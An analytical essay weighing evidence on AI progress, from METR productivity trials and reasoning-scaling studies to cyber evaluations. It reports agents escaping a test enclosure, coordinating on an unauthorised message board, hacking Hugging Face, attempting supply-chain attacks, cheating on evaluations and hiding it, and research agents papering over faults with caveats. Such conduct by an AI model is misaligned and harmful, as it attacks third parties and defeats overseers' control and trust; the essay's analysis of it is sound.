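In the best-known trial, run in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Much of the extra time went to reading, correcting and discarding what the AI wrote. These programmers knew the code unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than most programmers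 would.

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. The trial was also becoming less reliable, because many participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so the true benefit was probably larger than METR measured.

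People in the first trial believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower. This is a reason to discount the poll in which nearly all of OpenAI's researchers preferred the newest model. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 are far better than the tools in that trial, but a preference is still weak evidence of how much time someone saves.

In another METR study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 fixes that AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers are inconsistent, and these four accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had actually adopted, but the rejection rate was still about half after METR corrected for this. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism,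 as a human contributor would, so the study doesn't establish that they couldn't have produced acceptable code. It does show that fixes that pass the tests are often not good enough for maintainers to accept.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation and game design. They gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. A typical project had taken a freelancer more than ten hours, and many required agents to produce and inspect video or three-dimensional models, which they did very poorly.

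That result is a year old, so it is weak evidence of performance today. In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%. His guess is compatible with rapid improvement, since even 10% would be four times the original record, though a model with that score would still fail nine projects in ten.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and writing code faster doesn't speed up any of that. Because the economists' result concerns economic output, it can't show that the models improved slowly. A much better model might produce the same pattern if people remained the bottleneck.

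### Research without an answer key

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents directly on open-ended research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on a question that human researchers have already answered in work they haven't yet published. The agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't find it online, and the people who review its work have spent months on the same problem.

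*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, is a team's summary of its own experiment. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and their own computing power to produce a paper on each. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, "unambiguously" according to the summary. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

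The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents did the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they soon dropped those directions based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, they added caveats to the paper instead of running better experiments. They also stopped with more than half of their credit unspent and broke explicit rules on the paper's length.

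Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. A program can check whether a paper is too long or a budget is unspent, so companies could train models to avoid both. Recognizing when evidence is too weak to justify abandoning a promising idea is closer to the judgment that METR's evaluation designers found lacking, and no program can score it immediately.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and AI as Normal Technology says the reviewers may have preferred their own approach to the agent's. But the logs support the verdict regardless of the reviewers' taste. The study shows that two of the best models of mid-2026 failed at this kind of work. It didn't compare them with earlier models, so it can't tell us how fast models are getting better at it.

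### How far real work lags behind the tests

These results weaken the capability reply wherever it relies on how high models score on benchmarks. Even a model with a time horizon of a working week probably can't do half an hour of a person's job without supervision. The results also make the rate of progress less certain, because that rate depends heavily on how reliable the work has to be.

These results do not show a plateau. From March to October, OpenAI's success rates doubled for the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 for the longer ones, which suggests that progress continued unless researchers were handing over easier and easier tasks. METR's second trial with programmers also had better results for AI than its first, though the margins of error are wide.

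The length of the delay is still disputed. Claude Mythos reached an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's benchmark in early 2026. Naam's figure for real research tasks at OpenAI is 16 minutes, and if that horizon doubled every 19 months, it would reach four hours in late 2032. If one request in ten was impossible, the horizon is already 26 minutes and doubles about every nine months, so it would reach four hours in the spring of 2029. The assumption about impossible requests therefore moves the date by more than three years, and seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which date is closer.

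Tests of messier work are still improvised. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some of the best attempts, including simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He finds the evidence for fast progress less decisive than it first looks, and models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

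## Whether the gains are new ability or more computation

AI could keep improving even if its current methods are close to their limit. On this view, pretrained models stalled in about 2024, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have hidden the stall. Reinforcement learning brought out skills the models already had, and longer reasoning raised scores by using more computation. The gains since o1 would be real but couldn't continue for long, because a company can bring out a hidden skill only once and can't multiply its computing bill by ten every year.

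### What many attempts reveal

The best-known evidence for hidden skills comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. They let each model try a problem up to hundreds of times, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

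$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (one that has only been pretrained) solves a problem on 2% of attempts. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.6%, so pass@256 is 99%. Training that raises that rate to 60% makes the model thirty times as likely to succeed on its first try, but it hardly changes pass@256, because the base model already almost always solved the problem within 256 tries.

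Training can even shrink the set of problems a model can solve. If training on ten problems like this one raises p to 60% on nine of them but lowers it to zero on the tenth, the average success rate on one try rises from 2% to 54%, while pass@256 drops from 99% to 90%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already had a reasonable chance of writing the trained models' solutions.

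Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is much harder.

The result makes sense because the training algorithm can't strengthen a solution the model never produces. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, doesn't have this limit, and it did widen the range of problems models could solve.

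However, these were small public models, and one of the coding models was trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues themselves thought that more training, or training on long interactions with an environment, might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, which could help because practice on easier problems may raise the model's chances on a hard one until an attempt succeeds and the algorithm can reinforce it.

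Whether an ability counts as new also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. With enough attempts, a program that typed random tokens would solve any problem. If a base model solves a problem once in a million tries, 256 attempts will almost never include a success. A model that solves the same problem 60% of the time can do something the base model can't do in practice.

This matters most for agents, because the chances of success at each stage multiply over a long task. If a base model gets each stage of a five-stage task right 2% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 300 million attempts. A trained model that gets each stage right 60% of the time will complete it about 8% of the time. The trained model needs no new ability at any single stage, yet only it can realistically complete the task, unless something checks the work after every stage. Epoch AI's *How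 persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of inference-time computation, though it reports no experiment testing this.

So the finding is good evidence about short problems and small models, and much weaker evidence that agents have gained nothing new.

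### How much longer reasoning contributes

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, accepts that reasoning models can do more, but thinks most of the improvement comes from letting them write more before they answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model that he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and read off what it would score at the base model's answer length. Any improvement at that length comes from better reasoning per token, and the rest comes from longer reasoning.

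| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's, so they cost about 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the gain to this extra computation. They compared the base model with the reasoning model in its "no thinking" mode and credited the improvement to training. But even in that mode, the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, and Ord corrected for this.

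This is one pair of models from early 2025, and Ord notes that comparing generations of reasoning models would be more informative. The split is also somewhat artificial, because training taught the model to make good use of an answer 30 times as long. Some of the gain listed under computation in the table therefore depends on a new skill.

Ord also argues, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that reinforcement learning is about to require a great deal of computation. On OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much computation for inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He infers that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

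Companies could accept such poor returns because reinforcement learning started out using very little computation, about 1% as much as pretraining in Ord's illustration. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes total training computation.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computation | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
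| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Judging by a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought a tenfold increase might give other companies one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which cheap gains would end. He estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

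Epoch AI doubts these figures. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in computation as the one DeepSeek used. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that charts like OpenAI's make it hard to tell whether o1 used its extra computation better than a model that just made repeated attempts. The charts are a weak basis for an estimate as large as a million.

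The strong results of 2026 don't refute Ord, though. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February, he expected some further gains and thought any appreciable slowdown would come in 2027 or later.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

METR's time horizons don't include the cost of reaching them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated that cost from one of METR's charts. He divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need to do it. This gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a human software engineer's, which is about $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $40 an hour at the task length where it was cheapest and $350 at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. The corresponding rates for Grok 4 were much lower, at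 40 cents and $13.

If the hourly rate rises as horizons get longer, METR's chart will show abilities that are too expensive for most employers to use. Ord found some sign that the rate is rising, but he had data on only a handful of models, and he suspected that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that larger tasks also cost more when people do them. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, asks whether newer models use more computation relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If that ratio stays constant, the tasks AI can complete can keep getting longer without AI becoming less competitive with people. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a rise in the ratio, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical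 Olympiad.

Ord's hourly rate is already cost divided by human time, so he and Redwood Research mostly agree about what to measure. They disagree about the trend, and neither has good data on it. The charts in Redwood's post use invented numbers to illustrate the argument. A commenter on the post proposed testing the trend by comparing how fast costs double with how fast horizons double. METR could do this if it measured the cost at which each model stops improving.

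Ord also says that companies were already spending more on deploying models than on training them. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on computation for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. The $4.1 billion presumably includes experiments as well as final training runs, so Anthropic may still have spent more on inference than on training, but inference was not yet most of its spending on computation.

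### The falling price of a fixed ability

A new ability that is expensive at first may soon become cheap. On FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of a little over fivefold a year. Epoch thinks the general trend is very roughly a five- to tenfold fall each year. Prices fall as chips improve and as companies find more efficient ways to run models and distill larger models into smaller ones.

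*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same range using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Both findings can be true because companies spend the savings on longer reasoning and larger models.

They then estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price, which tests Ord's argument more directly than the price of any one model. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast, and the best score available below a fixed price had levelled off. About 85% of the progress remained on AIME-style mathematics and about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, though the SWE-bench comparison included only 13 models. In mathematics, a model that cost ten cents to test scored roughly as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier.

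The mathematics result and Ord's 92% seem to conflict because they measure different things. Ord compared two models at a single moment and divided the gain between new ability and more computation. Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half, during which long reasoning became cheap enough to fit an old budget. Much of the gain that Ord attributes to more computation in early 2025 was therefore available later at the earlier price.

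More recent data are less favourable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost per completed task, but he had token counts from only one date and couldn't test Emberson and Roodman's estimate that this cost falls about thirteenfold a year.

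Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, whereas the estimates of a faster fall track the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Someone who wants one particular ability needs only the cheapest model that has it. But the cheapest models in Zhu's data also fell in price more slowly than the other studies found, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. The price of doing difficult real tasks is therefore probably falling less than tenfold a year.

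### One S-curve after another

If each method of improving AI eventually runs out, a chart of overall progress may not show it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's chart could be hiding exactly this. In February they took the 15 record-holding models in METR's data, up to November 2025, and fitted a formula in which base ability and reasoning multiply each other:

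$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The functions b and r represent base ability and reasoning, and r applies only to reasoning models. Each is an S-curve whose percentage growth rate has fallen by half at its midpoint. Because the two are multiplied, the horizon can keep rising after b has flattened, as long as r is still rising steeply. The observed trend then looks much like one continuous exponential.

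In their fit, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They also fitted a single S-curve to the whole record, and its midpoint, June 2025, had already passed.

Both versions fit the horizons better than METR's exponential when error is measured in hours or minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours their versions. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a tenfold error the same weight at ten seconds as at ten hours, while error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues' two-curve formula also has more adjustable numbers than METR's, and they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They offer a plateau as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have proved it.

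Later results count heavily against the single curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint value. The best horizons around June 2025, the curve's midpoint, were between one and a half and two hours, so horizons should have stopped rising at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours eight months later, and METR's changes to its tasks are far too small to explain the difference.

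The two-curve version is harder to rule out. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5's 137 minutes at METR's original rate, doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve could at most double after its midpoint, so the limit would be around 14 hours, or somewhat more if base ability still had room to grow. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is well above that, but the lower estimate of 17 hours, which allows for errors in METR's task lengths, is close enough that the two-curve version could still fit. However, the horizon also grew faster than METR's original exponential, and its growth does not appear to have levelled off so far.

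Somebody could rescue the model by adding a third S-curve, perhaps for agents. With enough curves it would fit any history, and it would differ from an exponential only when companies stopped finding advances that add new curves. A fair test would fix the number of curves in advance, then compare the forecasts with horizons measured on tasks that people have timed. An exponential predicts a constant doubling time, whereas the S-curves predict that each doubling will take longer than the last. Testing every new AI model with its reasoning switched off would also help, because the formula predicts that those scores have almost stopped rising.

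### Whether base models stalled

The available evidence suggests that models are also improving without longer reasoning. To produce each token, a model runs once through all its parameters, which is called a forward pass. If newer models solve harder problems in a single forward pass, longer reasoning can't be the cause. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that the ability to solve problems this way appeared to be growing exponentially. It thought reinforcement learning was not driving the trend, and that the trend might depend on larger models.

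Larger pretraining runs therefore probably contributed to the models of 2026, but better data or distillation could explain some of the improvement, and Epoch doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Scaling still helped a year earlier, because GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much computation as its predecessor according to the discussion thread, has the highest score of any non-reasoning model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

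Reasoning that takes heavy computation can also improve the next base model. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go. Its first network judged moves by something like intuition. The training program combined that network with a search through thousands of possible continuations, which made it a much stronger but slow player. The program then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, so that it could play better without searching, and repeated the cycle. This is easier in Go than it would be for most human work, because Go has a clear winner. But where a machine can check the results, a gain that first required heavy computation can become a lasting part of the model.

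Slower growth in computation would still slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computation. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow seriously but remain far from a plateau, with time horizons doubling about every 285 days instead of every 131. The paper's range for the algorithmic share is 31% to 71%, which gives doubling times between roughly 6 and 14 months.

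### Who can pay for an expensive ability

If training only brings out skills that a base model already has, then anyone who can download a model with a hidden dangerous skill may be able to bring that skill out. In Ord's illustration, the first round of reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training. Someone with a reliable way to check results might not need to train the model at all, since a few hundred attempts could be enough. Tests that give a base model one try at each problem would miss such a skill.

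A plateau after another S-curve would limit what the best systems can do, which would make the most extreme scenarios less likely. But models would keep the abilities they already have, and those could continue to get cheaper to use.

If an ability requires a lot of computation each time it is used, fewer people can use it. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, a company can run only 1% as many tasks at once on the same chips. That would delay the replacement of large numbers of workers. It is much less of an obstacle to a government or an AI company that needs the ability only a few times and could use 100,000 times the usual computation on one important problem.

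This also weakens rules that depend on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. This is an upper estimate, because many methods stop helping long before that point. But the model would be below the threshold however its owner used it.

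How long an ability stays with the richest users depends on which price trend applies. The last column assumes that each rate continues.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
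| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

If an ability costs $1 million per use when a laboratory first demonstrates it, it would cost $10,000 two to nine years later. Governments could use that time to prepare defences if they learn of the ability when it first appears and don't wait until it is cheap.

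## Whether the gains reach cyberattack and biological weapons

Most of the evidence that AI kept improving comes from mathematics and software. People who cite this improvement as a warning of catastrophe therefore also need to show that it extends to abilities that could contribute directly to mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen.

### A common factor behind test scores

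One reason to expect the gains to spread is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Alexander used this finding against Pinker. It comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

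Each model is then a point in a space with eight dimensions, one per benchmark. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the models differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first direction, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and the second and third mainly distinguished models that were unusually good at mathematics or code.

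A simple case shows how strong this is. If all eight benchmarks had the same spread of scores and every pair had the same correlation r, the share of the variation along the first direction would be

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + 7r}{8}$$

A share of 80% then means a correlation of about 0.77 between any two tests. That is high for tests as different as grade-school arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

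Ruan and colleagues also used these directions to fit a curve to weaker models, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks. The forecast weighted HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, heavily. So at least in that generation of models, people could tell from simple coding tests how well a model would perform as an agent.

But the correlation may come from differences in pretraining. The 77 models differed greatly in how much computation went into pretraining, and within each family the general score rose steadily with the logarithm of that computation. More pretraining improves nearly every ability at once, so two abilities can rise together even if neither improves the other. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems may instead improve mainly mathematics. The models in the main analysis had only been pretrained, so they can't show how reasoning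 training affects the pattern.

None of the eight benchmarks involved attacking a computer or working in a laboratory, either. The correlation makes it more likely that dangerous abilities will improve along with other abilities, but it can't establish what a model could do in the real world.

### Hacking as a checkable task

Cyberattack is the dangerous ability closest to what reasoning models practise, because an attempt to break into a computer usually either works or doesn't. Security trainers use exercises called capture the flag, in which players break into a system to retrieve hidden text. A program can check that text as easily as it can check the answer to a sum.

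The skills needed to attack and repair software also overlap. Finding a flaw means reading unfamiliar code, guessing what it does in a case its author didn't foresee, testing the guess and trying again. Fixing a bug requires much the same skills. A company that trained its models only to repair software would probably also make them better at attacking it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, has tracked their cyber capabilities since 2023. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts.

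Those exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from first looking around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. The attacker starts with access to the network, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment.

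AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the later results in the table. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its training.

| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none (16 of 32 steps on average) | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
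| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample. The Decoder reported two completions for GPT-5.5 from an earlier round of AISI's tests, so repeating the test changed the count by one. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would still give the newer one a lead as large as 6 completions to 3 nearly one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

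Doubling the rate of complete takeovers also requires only a small gain on each step. If the 32 steps are equally hard, a model that completes the whole attack 30% of the time gets past each step about 96% of the time. To complete it 60% of the time, the model needs to get past each step about 98% of the time, which would be a gain of two points on an ordinary benchmark.

AISI also estimates time horizons on a separate set of self-contained security tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether this was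 the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

This measure has the same weakness as METR's, a shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without that limit the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. However, the trend before Mythos doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

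The result is very different from OpenAI's record of its own research work, where the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time barely grew between March and October. That may be because a security task like this one has a clear goal and a clear sign of success.

### What the ranges leave out

The simulated networks have nobody watching for intruders and no software to block them, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had gained access. It can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

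Whether a network is defended matters because much of an agent's strength comes from trying again after a failure. A failed attempt on an undefended network only uses a few tokens, but on a defended one it may alert somebody who then shuts the intruder out. A model could therefore do well on an undefended test range by making dozens of noisy attempts that would get it caught on a bank's network.

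Cheating may also have made some scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the flag hasn't shown the skill the exercise was meant to measure. But a model that gets round the rules of a hacking test may be showing some of the ability that worries people.

Results for the best commercial model are weak evidence of what criminals can use, because companies refuse many requests and monitor their customers. Models that anyone can download don't have that protection. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this finding can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will also improve as sharply as Mythos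 Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's own safety rules, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

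Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, is weak evidence because Astra had probably read about some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

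The evidence from real products is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model tried to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Security experts supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

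Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, got a more mixed result. It gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

That seems to conflict with a rating whose two conditions both refer to hardened targets. The test setups may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort, with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. OpenAI has also published details of only two such products, although its rule refers to "many". The rating is therefore a judgment about what the evidence suggests, and a cautious company might have made it slightly early. The label had disadvantages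 for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. But a reputation for powerful models also attracts investors, which is a reason to give Irregular's count more weight than the label.

Either way, the newer model solved two and a half times as many real-system challenges as the one before it, which is very hard to reconcile with a stall in this field.

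### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used these abilities against a real company without being asked to. They were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

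OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times during 122 attempts at two of its security exercises. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper on the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to win over the maintainer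 of a public software project. It was attempting a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already use and trust. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

### Poor engineering and old methods

Many commentators think these episodes reveal more about the companies than about AI. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, attributes them mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices could fix. It adds that AI-enabled hacking has so far applied traditional methods faster or with more sophistication.

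An essay in Breakthrough Journal by two self-described long-standing supporters of technological progress gives more detail. OpenAI had set the agents impossible tasks, allowed them almost unlimited computing power, confined them poorly and turned off the safeguards used in its products. Earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents had learned to cheat and hide it. Many of the methods they used were decades old. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

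This is largely right as an account of how to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says that its production safeguards at the time would have stopped the attack, although the company was judging its own product. In a simulation that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Better training and ordinary security evidently help a lot.

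Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reasonably argues that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests doesn't establish that Astra will stay within its instructions in every setting. On 28 September AISI reported that in AISI's simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29% of runs for Astra and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off.

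The attack required both bad engineering and better models, so the engineering explanation is much less convincing as an argument that capability doesn't matter. The badly built enclosure explains how the agents got out of the test, but not how they got into another company's systems. A model from early 2024, which could barely manage a beginner's exercise, would have failed in the same enclosure with the same instructions.

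It is also not very reassuring that the methods were old, because old methods still work on systems that have been left unsecured. Expert hackers have always been scarce and have had to choose their targets. Hundreds of agents that can apply familiar methods day and night would remove much of that limit. Criminals and hostile governments, unlike OpenAI, would have no wish to restore the safeguards.

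The repeated failures also count against the idea that known practices will be enough. These practices were available to OpenAI in July and to AISI, which specialises in such risks, two weeks later, but both fell short. It is reasonable to expect both organisations to improve, but less reasonable to assume that every organisation with a capable model will do better than they did.

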